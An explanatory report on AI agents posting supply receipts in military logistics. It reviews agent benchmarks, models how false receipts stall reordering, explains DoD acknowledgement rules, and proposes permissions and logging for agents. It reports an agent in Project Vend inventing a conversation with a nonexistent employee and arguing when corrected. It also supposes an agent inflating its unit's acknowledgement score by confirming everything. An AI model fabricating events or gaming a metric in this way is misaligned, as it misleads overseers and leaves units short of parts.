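Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran a similar test with real goods. Its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while staff of Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, did the physical work. At one point the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and it argued when a real employee corrected it. Unlike a wrong date that can be traced to a real email, this claim had no document behind it. In a second phase, with newer models,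 Anthropic told the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, because it had tended to promise customers early delivery. One office shop is a small sample, but it resembles a storeroom more closely than the other trials do.

### What newer agents do

Newer models cope much better with long tasks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor test, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a competitive version in which three recent models ran rival machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An agent that broke down whenever a delivery was late could hardly have earned that much. But the balance does not show how often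 the agent was wrong about whether a delivery had arrived and then recovered.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five 2026 models in *AutoVend*, running each three times. The agents managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with one shared warehouse and a choice of 1,372 products. The simulation based demand on a real vending company's sales records. Orders took three days to reach the warehouse, and moving goods from there to a machine required a paid visit.

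All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan, whereas in the 2025 test every model went bankrupt in at least one run. On simulated day 170 of one run, the model Kimi K3 tried to send goods to seven sites. The simulator refused all 49 transfers because the warehouse did not have enough of those products. The agent had seen 4,701 units in total in the warehouse, and an order was still on its way. It ended the day and waited for the delivery, as the 2025 models should have done.

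The agent had still planned from a total without checking which items made it up. A military planner might make the same mistake by seeing that a container is full and assuming it holds filters. Another case suggests that corrections may not last. GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four units of a product at each of four sites when the warehouse had three units left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four requests again. If a supervisor at a depot corrected an agent's receipt, the agent might well repeat the mistake the following week unless someone also changed its instructions or the software around it. Shi and colleagues chose these single episodes to illustrate kinds of failure, not to measure how common those failures are.

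The study also compared the agents with an ordinary inventory formula that kept track of outstanding orders and delivery times. The formula finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with an average of 309,000, while the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. The formula's results were also steadier, varying by about 1 percent across three versions of the simulated world, while the models' results varied by roughly 11 to 46 percent over repeated runs of the same version. Roberts has made a similar case at the Defense Logistics Agency, which considered tools such as ChatGPT and decided that its main logistics work needed more accurate and predictable software. A depot has little reason to give an agent a job that a fixed rule can do. Agents are more useful when the evidence is messy, such as when a carrier's email does not match any order number, but mistakes about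 arrivals are also easiest to make in those cases.

Neither Vending-Bench nor *AutoVend* requires an agent to record that goods have arrived. The simulator adds them to the inventory on arrival, and the agent cannot enter them early. The tests therefore measure whether an agent wrongly believes that goods have arrived, but not whether it would record them as received. *AutoVend* also makes it fairly easy to tell what has arrived, since every order takes exactly three days and the agent gets a daily report of the stock in transit. A test closer to depot work would hide the true stock from the agent, let it write its own stock records, and compare the two after some late, short and misdirected deliveries.

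Another family of tests does let agents write to a database. In *τ-bench* (2025), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, an agent acts as a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes orders or bookings. A program then compares the database with the one that correct service would have produced. An agent fails if it tells a customer that it has made an exchange but never enters it in the database. The 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and in the shop it succeeded on all eight attempts at a task less than a quarter of the time. Those results are now out of date, since by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 98.7 percent for GPT-5.2 on the telephone-support tasks in a successor test, *τ²-bench*.

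That score is encouraging for entries whose truth depends only on other records. An agent that can follow a returns policy can probably also cancel a requisition correctly or copy a shipping date into the right file. But the method compares the agent's database with a correct one, which a test's designers can write because they decide what happened. Nobody at a base has the correct figure for the filters until someone counts them. The telephone-support tasks come somewhat closer to that problem, because the agent must ask the customer to carry out some steps on their own phone and report the result. A receiving agent would depend on a storekeeper in the same way, though a real storekeeper may be busy or may guess.

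### When several agents share the work

A large depot would probably use more than one agent. One might read carriers' messages, another match them to orders, and a third update the accounts. Dividing the work could make false entries more likely, though this is an inference from how the records work, not a test result.

Agents that share a stock account could copy bad practices from one another. If one agent closes old orders without evidence of delivery and the system accepts the entries, other agents that look up past cases will find examples of how to clear a backlog this way. The supply system would rarely reject such an entry because it cannot detect that the goods are missing. The risk arises only where agents can see each other's work.

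When several agents share the work, it could also be unclear which one is responsible for checking. The agent that posts the receipt might treat the quantity as checked because another agent read the carrier's email, when that agent had checked only that the email was genuine. Making one agent or person responsible for asking who counted the goods would address this, but a lead agent still couldn't confirm the quantity without a count to consult.

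### Agents and tired clerks

Clerks also post receipts for goods they have not counted, misread document numbers at the end of a shift and close old orders before an inspection. Roberts makes a similar point when he urges his agency not to wait for perfect data: "We are already making decisions based on imperfect data." Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison, which would give agents and experienced supply clerks the same messy deliveries and count the false receipts from each.

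Agents are probably better than people at work that consists of reading. A person who has to search 25 systems for one order will be tempted to stop early. An agent can search them all for every order on the list and compare every document number with similar ones, which might prevent the March order for filters from being confused with the April one. Agents may also notice patterns that people miss. In its best run on Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human player did not discover.

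A clerk who is unsure about a pallet can walk to the loading bay and look, and one who works beside the storeroom may already know that no truck came that day. An agent can't check the bay or notice that no truck came unless someone gives it a camera, a scanner or a person to ask. It can also make mistakes faster. A tired clerk might wrongly close a dozen orders in an afternoon, while an agent with one bad rule for reading delivery notices could wrongly close thousands before anyone complained.

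An agent might help most with missing entries, which were the problem in the Iraq campaigns. Many units in 2003 never acknowledged their supply orders, and somebody had to chase them. An agent could have written to each of those units every morning, listed the orders still open and asked a storekeeper what was on the shelf. It would not have needed to post receipts itself.

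## What a false receipt does to stock and reordering

When an agent posts a receipt for 200 filters that never came, it adds them to the stock account that supply software uses to decide when to order more. The unit can then run out of filters without any order going out. An agent that only writes to storekeepers doesn't change that account.

### The reorder rule

A common way to manage an item is to watch one figure, its inventory position. DoD (2018), the US Defense Department's manual on demand and supply planning, defines it like this:

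*inventory position = stock on hand + stock due in − stock due out*

Stock due out means requests that the storeroom has recorded but cannot yet fill. The formula includes stock due in because otherwise the software would order again every day while a shipment was on its way. When the position falls to a set level, called the reorder point, the software places an order. The reorder point has to cover what the unit will use while it waits:

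*reorder point = expected demand during the wait + safety level*

Suppose a unit uses 10 oil filters a day and waits 15 days for each order of 200. With no safety level, its reorder point is 150. On day 0 it has 120 filters on the shelf and 200 due on day 10, so its position is 320. If the shipment comes on time, the position falls to 150 on day 17, the unit reorders, and the next 200 filters arrive on day 32, just as the shelf empties.

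### One shipment, three outcomes

Now suppose something goes wrong with the shipment due on day 10. The example assumes that nobody records mechanics' requests when the shelf is empty, so stock due out stays at zero.

In case A the shipment is lost and nobody posts a receipt. The shelf empties on day 12. The position is then 0 on hand plus 200 due in, which is above 150, so the software orders nothing. On day 29 the deadline for acknowledging the shipment prompts the unit to report that it never came. The 200 filters come off the due-in record, the position drops to zero and the software orders again. The replacement arrives on day 44, after the shelf has been empty for 32 days.

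In case B the shipment is also lost, but on day 10 an agent posts all 200 filters as received. The record now shows 220 filters, but the shelf holds only 20. Two days later the shelf is empty and the record shows 200. Since the storekeeper has no filters to issue, the recorded balance stays at 200, and no order goes out. The example supposes that someone counts the shelf on day 90 and corrects the balance to zero. New filters then arrive on day 105, after 93 days with an empty shelf.

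In case C the shipment arrives on day 10 and the storekeeper shelves it, but nobody posts the receipt. Mechanics draw filters as usual and the storekeeper logs each one, so the recorded balance falls below zero after day 12. The routine order still goes out on day 17. On day 29 the unit reports the first shipment missing, the position drops from 230 to 30, and the software orders 200 more filters to replace it. They arrive on day 44, when the shelf still holds 80 filters. The unit never runs out, but it has 20 days' more supply than it needs.

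The first four columns of figures show how things stand on day 20.

| Case | On the shelf | Recorded on hand | Recorded due in | Inventory position | Total days with an empty shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment arrives, receipt posted | 120 | 120 | 200 | 320 | 0 |
| A: lost, no receipt posted | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 32 |
| B: lost, false receipt posted | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 93 |
| C: arrives, no receipt posted | 120 | −80 | 400 | 320 | 0 |

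### Why the false receipt does more harm

Cases A and B have the same inventory position because a receipt, true or false, only moves the 200 filters from "due in" to "on hand". The reorder rule had therefore already failed in case A, where it counted 200 filters that were never going to arrive.

Case A ends sooner because a due-in entry has a date, and once that date passes, someone can ask about the overdue order. The false receipt turns that entry into a stock balance, which nobody has to check by any particular date. The extra 61 empty days in case B are the time between the report on day 29 and the count on day 90. If the unit didn't count its filters until day 365, the shelf would be empty for 368 days.

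Recording the mechanics' unfilled requests would help in case A. The position would keep falling by 10 a day even with the shelf empty and reach 150 on day 17, so a replacement would arrive on day 32. Recording the requests would probably not help in case B, where the records show 200 filters in stock. The DoD manual defines a back order as the part of a request that is "not immediately available for issue", so the software is likely to send the storekeeper to the shelf instead of opening a back order.

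Case C is a different kind of error, one that wastes money and storage space but leaves the mechanics with their filters. It is also easier to find from the records alone, because a stock balance of minus 80 is impossible. The armed forces have made this kind of error on a much larger scale. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, describes a Navy warehouse that was missing from the service's property records and held $126 million of aircraft parts. Some were for the F-14, which the Navy had retired in 2006, but others filled more than $20 million of orders for which the Navy would otherwise have bought new parts. In February 2026 GAO reported that an Air Force system did not accurately record equipment that contractors returned, so the service risked buying equipment it already had.

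An unposted delivery can still leave mechanics without parts if nobody knows where the parts are, as happened with the ration containers in Iraq. Finding them ends the shortage the same day, but after a false receipt there are no parts to find, and the unit has to wait another 15 days.

### Small errors that add up

A smaller false receipt would delay the next order without stopping it. If the record shows 100 filters too many, it reaches the reorder point of 150 when only 50 are left. Those 50 run out in five days, but the order takes 15 days to arrive, so the shelf is empty for 10 days. Unless someone corrects the balance, the shortage recurs in every 30-day cycle. A second false receipt for 100 would raise the error to 200. The recorded balance would then never fall to the reorder point, and orders would stop.

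Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, showed that a small error is enough to cause this. They simulated a year in a shop that sells about 10 units of a product a day, waits three days for deliveries and orders 50 units whenever the total in stock and on order falls to 41. With accurate records, the shop fails to meet 0.5 percent of demand. They then made a few units disappear, as theft would, without changing the record, and ran each version 500 times.

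When the losses equalled 1 percent of demand, or one unit every ten days, the shop failed to meet 17 percent of demand. At 2.4 percent, it failed to meet more than half. Losses of 1 percent come to about 36 units over the year, just under the reorder point of 41. Once the error passes 41, the shelf can be empty while the record stays above the reorder point, and replenishment "freezes", in Kang and Gershwin's term. By the same arithmetic, a single false receipt for an ordinary order of 50 would add more error to the record than a year of losses at 1 percent, and would freeze the shop's ordering as soon as the real stock ran out.

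Faster delivery made the problem worse. A shop that gets its orders sooner can hold less spare stock, so it has less to absorb an error. With instant delivery, losses of 1 percent left about three quarters of demand unmet. A false receipt would therefore do more harm to an armed force that has cut its stocks because deliveries have become quicker. Extra safety stock gives some protection, but for the filters in case B, the reorder point would have to rise from 150 to at least 200 before the software ordered any.

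The simulation assumes worse conditions than most real stores face. In it, nobody corrects the record all year, and every error overstates the stock. Customers who find an empty shelf also leave without placing an order, which a mechanic who needs a filter is less likely to do.

### How often stock records are wrong

Real stock records contain many errors. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 percent were wrong. The average error was five units, or about 35 percent of the stock on the shelf, according to a summary in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025). A record off by a single unit counts as wrong, and most such errors do little harm. DeHoratius and Raman estimated in a simulation that frozen replenishment cost the retailer about 1 percent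 of sales, though they thought this estimate was too low.

Rekik and colleagues tested whether correcting stock records affects sales. At a British grocery chain, they again found that about 65 percent of records were wrong, across 11 stores and about 24,000 products. They then chose two similar stores that had both counted their stock about six months earlier, and had one count everything again. Over the next two months, that store's sales were about 11 percent higher than predicted from the other store's results.

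All of the gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock. Correcting records that had understated it, the error in case C, had no measurable effect on sales. Counting products whose records were already right had no measurable effect either, so tidying the shelves does not explain the gain. The trial compared only one store with another, so the 11 percent is a rough figure, and sales do not include the cost of carrying surplus goods. But the trial is the most direct evidence available that overstated and understated records do different kinds of damage.

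An overstated record does not always mean an empty shelf. DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores*, had students count about 500 products in each of ten German drugstores. They found 31 percent of the records wrong, but only 0.4 to 2.0 percent of products, depending on the store, were out of stock while the record showed some on hand, as with the filters in case B. A false receipt for a whole order is far more likely to cause this than an ordinary error of a few units.

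These figures come from shops, where customers cause many of the errors by stealing or misplacing goods. Fewer outsiders enter a military storeroom, so its error rate could be quite different, but it has other sources of error. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study by Rinehart of a US government supply facility, in which about 80 percent of the discrepancies came from the procedures for correcting them. An agent told to clear overdue orders would be carrying out such a procedure.

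### Payment, forecasts and readiness

The false receipt also affects payments and claims. If the unit bought the filters directly from a manufacturer, the entry may release the payment, because a paying office typically compares the invoice with the order and the receipt, and all three now show 200 filters. If the filters came from government stock, the supply agency may already have charged the unit. To get a credit, or to support a claim against the carrier, the unit has to show that the filters never came, but its own records now list them as received.

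The false receipt also adds the missing filters to the service's financial accounts as property. According to GAO, auditors of the Army's 2024 financial statements found that the Army did not consistently design, carry out and document controls over its account for ammunition, spares and repair parts. An auditor who compared the agent's receipt with the order would find that they matched.

A false receipt distorts forecasts because software usually estimates future demand from past demand. In case B the storekeeper issues 120 filters in the first 90 days, although the mechanics needed 900. Software that averaged those 90 days would forecast demand of 1.3 filters a day and lower the reorder point from 150 to 20. Even after the count on day 90 corrected the balance, the unit would order its next filters far too late. The DoD manual says managers must be able to adjust forecasts distorted by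 erroneous data, but they would first have to know about the demand that nobody recorded. In case C, demand looks too high to the supplier, which receives an extra order for 200 filters, as suppliers did when units in Iraq ordered twice.

For expensive parts that depots repair and reissue, a false receipt can affect other units. Under the manual, managers are to make such stock visible at every level and subtract it from what they would otherwise buy or repair. If an agent falsely records that a transmission arrived at one base, a manager might decide not to buy one for another base.

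The manual also expects services with suitable models to estimate the readiness of equipment from the parts in stock. On day 50 of case B, such a model would count 20 days' supply of filters as in stock, while the unit's maintenance report might list trucks out of service because they needed a filter. Anyone who read both would have good reason to have someone check the storeroom, but different staff may handle the two reports.

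### When an empty shelf leads to a complaint

The shelf in case B might not stay empty for 93 days, because the mechanics would complain long before the count. In a well-run storeroom, case B could end sooner than case A. Suppose the first mechanic to find the shelf bare tells the storekeeper on day 12, and the storekeeper corrects the balance that day. New filters arrive on day 27, after 15 empty days, compared with 32 in case A. The error is easier to notice in case B because the record shows 200 filters on hand while the shelf is empty. In case A, the record shows none on hand and 200 on the way, which looks like an ordinary delay.

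The false receipt does more harm than the reported loss only if the correction comes more than 17 days after the shelf empties. For a filter that mechanics need ten times a day, a competent storekeeper should beat that easily. Several things can prevent it:

- The unit may have plenty of old stock. With 600 filters on the shelf, nobody would go without for two months, and by then it would be harder to find out what had happened to the shipment.
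- Mechanics may get the part some other way, as they did in Iraq, so that the shortage never appears in the supply records.
- The complaint may go to someone who answers it from the record. A help-desk agent asked about the filters could reply that the unit received them on day 10. The storekeeper might then spend a week looking for a misplaced box.

Software can also flag an item when requests for it suddenly stop. Kang and Gershwin suggest treating a day without sales as a sign of an empty shelf. In their simulated shop, the chance of a day without demand was less than one in a million. The same rule would flag the filters by day 13 or 14. The German drugstore chain that DeHoratius and colleagues studied puts products on a daily counting list when they have gone unsold for too long or have a negative stock balance. Its staff also walk the stores looking for empty shelves. Managers thought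 the walks were inefficient because most of the empty shelves staff found had accurate records. Even with both checks, some products were out of stock without the system showing it.

For slow-moving parts, a lack of requests is much weaker evidence that the shelf is empty. The drugstore chain expects a sale every day for many products, but only every few weeks for the slowest. If a unit needs a certain pump about once a month, at random, the chance of three months without a request is roughly 5 percent even when nothing is wrong. An alarm set for one week would send people to check full shelves, and one set for three months would be no faster than the count in case B. Parts that a unit stores only for war may not be requested for years, so an agent's false receipt for them could go unnoticed until the unit deploys.

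## Recording a receipt and closing an order when none arrives

People find a lost shipment sooner if someone has to ask about it by a fixed date. The American receipt acknowledgement procedure sets such dates for both the unit and its supplier. Since 2021 the rules have also allowed a supplier to close an order when no acknowledgement comes. This saves a lot of follow-up but does not show where the goods are. An agent with access to these records would work under both procedures and could easily mistake a closed order for a delivered one.

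### Posting and acknowledging

The current rules appear to be in a manual chapter that the Defense Logistics Agency issued in December 2022. The agency has since revised other chapters, including the one on receipts, which it updated in September 2024.

The procedure starts before any goods arrive, when the unit sets up its due-in record with an estimated delivery date. That date is supposed to equal the deadline for reporting that the goods have not come. For filters flown overseas, the record would show day 29 after shipment, even if the carrier expects to deliver them on day 10. An agent that posted a receipt on the estimated date would repeat the mistake of the vending-machine models, but it would be relying on a reporting deadline instead of a delivery forecast.

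When the filters arrive, the storekeeper posts a receipt to the unit's stock account. The Defense Logistics Agency's *ADC 1124 DODM4140 Receipt Timeframe* requires units to record the receipt and send the supplier an acknowledgement within five business days of getting the goods. A pallet that arrives on a Monday can therefore be missing from the stock records until the following Monday without anyone breaking a rule.

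If only part of an order arrives, the unit acknowledges that part. Suppose the supplier ships the 200 filters on two pallets of 100 and only one arrives. The unit acknowledges 100 filters and includes the transportation control number, if available, to show which pallet arrived. If the second pallet is still missing at the deadline, the unit reports the other 100 filters under code F, for goods not received. If neither pallet has arrived by then, it reports all 200 under the same code.

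The deadline for reporting missing goods runs from the date the carrier took them, as given in the shipment status. It is 12 days for destinations in the United States. Overseas, it is 29 days for the two faster transport categories, which generally go by air, and 76 days for the slowest. If the supplier hears nothing by the deadline, it sends a follow-up five days later, and the unit has 10 days to reply.

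A unit can also reply with code H, which means that it has looked into the order and found that the goods are still in transit. The supplier then keeps the order open and asks again after 45 days. A Navy ship whose goods are waiting ashore can answer with code G up to six times, which could keep an order open for about nine months. With these codes, an agent can answer truthfully when it has evidence of a delay but not of an arrival.

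### Mistakes that are hard to take back

The checks on an incoming acknowledgement catch very little. The exchange that routes messages rejects an acknowledgement in the older format if the quantity is blank or contains letters, or if the unit of issue is missing. But if an acknowledgement matches no shipment, the supplier's office keeps it as quality-control data and, under the manual, must not send a rejection to the unit that submitted it. An agent that typed the wrong document number would probably not be notified, and would have no reason to do things differently next time.

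A false report that supplies did not arrive is also easier to correct than a false report that they did. If a unit reports filters missing and they arrive a week later, it sends a new acknowledgement. If it acknowledges filters that never came, it is not supposed to correct the message, but has to explain the mistake in the remarks of a supply discrepancy report. The false acknowledgement stays in the record, and someone has to notice the remark in the other report to learn of the mistake.

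In the stock account, by contrast, a unit can change or cancel a receipt, but the rules for doing so are unsettled. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DEDSO Supply PRC DLMS Summit Meeting Minutes April 2026* (2026) describe proposal 1516, which would fill policy gaps on revising receipts and set timelines and reason codes. Officials at the meeting still had to find out whether the services' systems distinguish revising a receipt from reversing it. An earlier change, approved in 2018, would have put a reason for each reversal on the receipt message. The agency's *Implemented ADCs*, a list of completed and withdrawn changes, shows that it withdrew that change in August 2025.

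For now, anyone who lets an agent post receipts cannot count on a common way to reverse them. If an agent with a bad rule posted 3,000 receipts, its owners would want to reverse them as a batch, with the same reason attached to each, but they might have to do it differently in every service's system.

Goods that arrive without usable paperwork cause another kind of mismatch. If a storekeeper cannot identify the document number, the unit records the receipt under a number it assigns and sends no acknowledgement. The filters are on the shelf and in the stock account, but the supplier has no confirmation that they arrived.

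### Closing orders by default

Historically, about 10 percent of orders had no acknowledgement, and in 2018 the figure at the Defense Logistics Agency was 18 percent. At that higher rate, somebody would have to ask about 180,000 orders for every million shipments.

Most of the goods had probably arrived. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Revision Documenting Changes to the Material Receipt Acknowledgment (MRA) Report*, from about 2012, gives two reasons other than lost goods why the central record could lack an acknowledgement. Contractors who receive government stock were among the groups worst at sending acknowledgements. Medical customers did send them, but in a form that the central system could not always identify.

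In 2021 the Pentagon approved change 1343, which lets a supplier close an order when the unit never acknowledges receipt. The version in the Defense Logistics Agency's manual allows this once the 10 days for answering the follow-up have passed. The supplier sends the unit a supply status message with code D9, which means it has closed the order administratively without an acknowledgement. A second code shows whether the goods came from military stock (X) or directly from a vendor (Y).

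D9 is an assumed receipt, but unusually, the code shows why the order was closed and doesn't imply that anyone saw the goods. Analysts can download a separate report for each service that lists its D9 closures, with the item, quantity, unit price, shipping date and closing date. Auditors can use the report as a starting point, as they could the $1.2 billion gap of 2003, even though the orders have closed. Anyone checking whether assumed receipts were true could pick orders from the report and go and count the goods.

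Suppliers may not close orders for controlled items in this way. These are goods that need special handling or security, such as weapons and classified equipment, and the manual requires computer systems to exclude them automatically. A supplier can also exclude other goods, such as everything above a certain price. This is sensible because a week of inquiries about a missing acknowledgment would cost more than a $40 box of filters but less than a radio.

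### One air shipment

Suppose a carrier collects 200 filters from an American depot on Monday, June 1, 2026, and flies them to a base overseas. The first three columns of figures give days after shipment, and the last column gives the date for this order.

| Step | United States | Overseas, faster transport | Overseas, slowest transport | This order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit reports goods that have not come | 12 | 29 | 76 | June 30 |
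| Supplier sends a follow-up | 17 | 34 | 81 | July 5 |
| Reply is due, after which the supplier may close the order | 27 | 44 | 91 | July 15 |

If the base never replies, the supplier can send a D9 in mid-July. An older rule in the same chapter allows 30 days from the follow-up, or until August 4 for this order, before a missing reply goes into the management report on late acknowledgements. The supplier could therefore close the order almost three weeks before the unit counted as delinquent under that rule.

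The deadlines can also conflict. If the filters land on June 29, the storekeeper has until the following week to count and acknowledge them, but missing goods must be reported by the next day. A person at the base would see the pallet and wait. An agent with the rule "day 29 and no posted receipt, so report code F" would meet its deadline by telling the supplier that 200 filters were missing while they sat on the loading dock. The supplier might then start searching for a pallet that had already arrived.

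Now suppose the filters really are lost and the D9 arrives on day 44. The unit has to do something with its own due-in record, and there are three obvious choices. With the reorder point of 150 and the 15-day wait from the earlier example, they lead to quite different results:

- The unit leaves the 200 filters as due in. The inventory position stays at 200, so the software orders nothing.
- The unit removes them. The position falls to zero, the software orders that day, and new filters arrive on day 59, after 47 days with an empty shelf. If the first shipment turns up after all, the unit has a surplus.
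- The unit posts them as received, because the supplier's file is closed. The position stays at 200 and the record now shows filters on the shelf, so the shortage lasts until somebody complains or counts.

The last choice is the worst, and an agent told to make the unit's file agree with the supplier's would be likely to make it. A D9 should prompt a person to look for the goods. If they aren't there, the unit should remove them from the due-in record, coordinating with finance staff and keeping an auditable record of the removal, as the manual requires.

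### "Auto-receipt equates to auto-bill"

The Marine Corps objected to the change, arguing that "auto-receipt equates to auto-bill". If a supplier can assume that goods arrived, it can also charge for them, so a unit that receives nothing and doesn't report it still pays.

The strength of this objection depends on what triggers the bill. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DoD 4000.25-7-M* (2004), an older billing manual, allowed the government to bill a customer for a vendor's direct delivery after notice that the vendor had shipped the goods or that the customer had received them. Where notice of shipment is enough, the bill goes out before anyone considers a D9. But when a stock manager had one unit send goods to another, the bill did not go out until the receiving unit gave notice of receipt, so a billing system that treated a D9 as that notice would do what the Marines feared.

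For direct deliveries, suppliers' offices must pass acknowledgements to the people who pay vendors, for their payment files. An assumed receipt filed there without its D9 label could be mistaken for evidence that the vendor had delivered.

The adopted procedure makes the customer responsible for the remedy. A service can avoid administrative closure by acknowledging what arrives and reporting what doesn't, and after a D9 it can still send a late acknowledgement, report a discrepancy or dispute the bill. This seems reasonable for a storeroom with a working connection and enough staff, but it works much less well for a deployed unit with no data link, the kind of unit whose acknowledgements went missing in 2003. Such a unit might not see the follow-up or the D9 until long after the charge.

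The manual partly acknowledges this point. It tells suppliers to manage "the inherent material and/or financial risk involved in assuming receipt", and gives ordering services a similar instruction for the closures they receive. Before the change, an unanswered order was mostly the supplier's problem, because the supplier had to keep the record open. Now the supplier can close the record, and the customer has to object. The Marines were right about that shift, even if no D9 ever produced a bill by itself.

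Which message should settle the accounts is still an open question. At the April 2026 meeting, the Defense Logistics Agency and the services discussed another proposal, number 1511, on recognising revenue at a common point. The group favoured using the warehouse's release reply and the shipment status to reduce stock balances. At the time, the Navy's main business system reduced balances on a separate issue message, while the agency reduced owners' balances as early as the release order.

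### How far suppliers use D9

There seems to be no public count of orders closed with D9, so it is hard to say how common assumed receipts are. The manual has included the procedure since at least December 2022 and defines a report for it, but says only that suppliers "may" close orders this way. Each supplier can set its own thresholds.

Change 1343 was also absent from the Defense Logistics Agency's list of implemented changes in August 2026. This is only weak evidence that the services haven't finished adopting it, because the list also lacks change 1114, which introduced the present acknowledgement deadlines in 2016 and is in the manual. Most likely, some suppliers can use D9 and others cannot yet, but this is a guess from thin evidence.

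A D9 can go astray after it is sent, in the way DPAS described, because it travels as an ordinary supply status message. A unit that never recorded the order as due in might miss the notice that the supplier had closed it.

The regular reports on missing acknowledgements are also incomplete. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Defense Automatic Addressing System* (2016), the system does not track an order if the stock manager never sent a shipment status, so an order missing both the status and the acknowledgement can look better than one missing only the acknowledgement. For a shipment split at the warehouse, the existing rule counted the first receipt as the receipt for the whole shipment, although the same document instructs units to acknowledge every part. Acknowledging one pallet out of two could then take the order off the unanswered list. The reports also count "not received"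 as a response, which is reasonable for measuring whether units reply, but a high score does not prove that goods are arriving.

An agent judged by its unit's score could raise it to 100 percent by acknowledging everything.

### Expected, assumed, observed, accepted

The D9 code shows how an agent could record a conclusion without presenting it as a fact. To do this, a record of incoming goods needs at least four status values. Goods are *expected* when a supplier or carrier has reported sending them. They are *assumed* to have arrived when a deadline has passed and nobody has objected. They are *observed* when a person or device has had contact with them, and *accepted* when an authorised person has agreed that they are what the unit ordered and are fit for use.

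| Status | Nearest American record | Should it add to stock on hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Due-in record | No |
| Assumed | Order closed with D9 | No |
| Observed | Posted receipt based on a count | Yes, in the quantity observed |
| Accepted | Inspection or acceptance record | Already added; now free to issue |

The last column matters more than the names, because labelling goods as assumed doesn't help if the reorder software still adds them to the stock on hand. Assumed goods shouldn't stay in the due-in total for long either, as the first of the three responses to a D9 showed. The software could stop counting them towards the inventory position after a set period, though it would then sometimes order filters that the unit already had.

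Supply officials have wanted such distinctions before. The Defense Logistics Agency's *ADC379 870S SupplyStatus NavyBRAC*, on the transfer of some Navy supply work, refers to a request for a code to identify acknowledgements generated from a "virtual receipt". The request was evidently meant to distinguish receipts created within the records from those created at a loading dock.

The Defense Logistics Agency's more recent *ADC 1466 Establishing Ownership at Receipt* added two codes to the acknowledgement for goods that arrive without advance notice in the system. Y means the unit processed the receipt with documents, and Z means it did so without them. These codes are closer to what an agent would need because they describe the evidence for a receipt, which the quantity field does not. But Y already means a vendor's direct delivery in a D9 message. An agent reading an emailed summary might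 confuse the two meanings, whereas a program that reads each code from its own field will not.

New codes take a long time to reach the people who need them. DPAS's *Implement ADC 1466 Report Missing PMR Receiving Discrepancy* (2025) requests a change to one property system so that storekeepers can enter codes Y and Z and the sender can see them. The request's status was still "New" when DPAS posted it in June 2025, and nobody knew how many receipts would need a code. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *ADC 1114 Change MRA Times based on TDD* (2016), the central exchange expected to need 15 to 18 months to add code H, but only three or four months to change the deadlines in its reports.

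Adding four new values to every service's software could therefore take years. A base could add a status field to its own system much sooner, without changing the standard messages. Staff would need some training and a few seconds for each delivery. The standard messages would not include this field, so a planner at headquarters would still see only "received". An agent at the base should therefore hold back the standard receipt until the local status reaches "observed".

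### The writer of each entry

If an agent posts receipts through a clerk's account, nobody can later separate its entries from the clerk's. If the agent then proves to have a bad rule, the unit would have to recheck everything either of them wrote. The unit could find all the agent's receipts in one search if the agent had its own account.

Downloads of the central reports identify the computer system that sent a requisition and the address of the receiving unit, but not the person or program that wrote an acknowledgement, so the unit's own log would have to record that. Each entry should include the agent's name and version, the person responsible for it, the document or reading it relied on, and the times of the reading and the entry. The version matters because an update can change how an agent behaves without changing its account name.

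A record of when the agent last read the storeroom file would have helped explain why it reported the filters on the loading dock missing. If the log shows that the agent last checked the file at 6 a.m. and the truck came at 9, anyone can see that the filters arrived after the check.

This is probably the cheapest of the safeguards. Each system needs an account, some storage and perhaps a few days of an administrator's time, and storekeepers then have almost no extra work. The main cost is likely to be licences, if the software vendor charges for every account, but sharing a clerk's login to avoid that charge would not be worth the saving.

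### What an agent may post alone

It makes more sense to set an agent's permissions according to what each entry asserts and how hard it is to reverse than to have a person approve everything the agent writes. A storekeeper who has to approve hundreds of harmless updates will soon approve a harmful one as well.

| Entry | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question to a unit, carrier or supplier | Post alone | It asserts nothing about the goods |
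| Shipping date copied to the due-in record | Post alone | The source message can be checked |
| Acknowledgement of a receipt that a storekeeper posted | Post alone | It repeats an existing count |
| "Still in transit" (code H) | Post alone with a recent carrier report, otherwise draft | A wrong answer delays the next inquiry by 45 days |
| "Not received" (code F) | Draft | Someone should look on the dock first |
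| Receipt of goods | Draft, with the quantity left blank | Only a person's count or a device's reading can supply it |
| Removal of a due-in record without a receipt | Draft | Finance staff have to agree |
| Receipt based only on a shipping notice, a delivery forecast or a D9 | Never | Nobody has observed the goods |
| Change to the log of its own entries | Never | It would destroy the evidence of a mistake |

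Software already writes acknowledgements of the kind in the third row. The Defense Logistics Agency's *ADC 1292 Receipt Images for DAAS and System Generated MRAs* lets the central exchange create one for a service whose own software can't. The service sends the exchange a copy of the posted receipt, and the exchange turns it into an acknowledgement for the supplier, but only if the service has authorised this. A fixed program is a better tool than a language model for copying a number from one message to another.

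The safeguard has to apply to the receipt, because the acknowledgement follows from it automatically. If an agent wrongly posts a receipt for 200 filters to the stock account, the acknowledgement will be wrong too. Guarding only the acknowledgement would still leave the agent free to post the wrong receipt.

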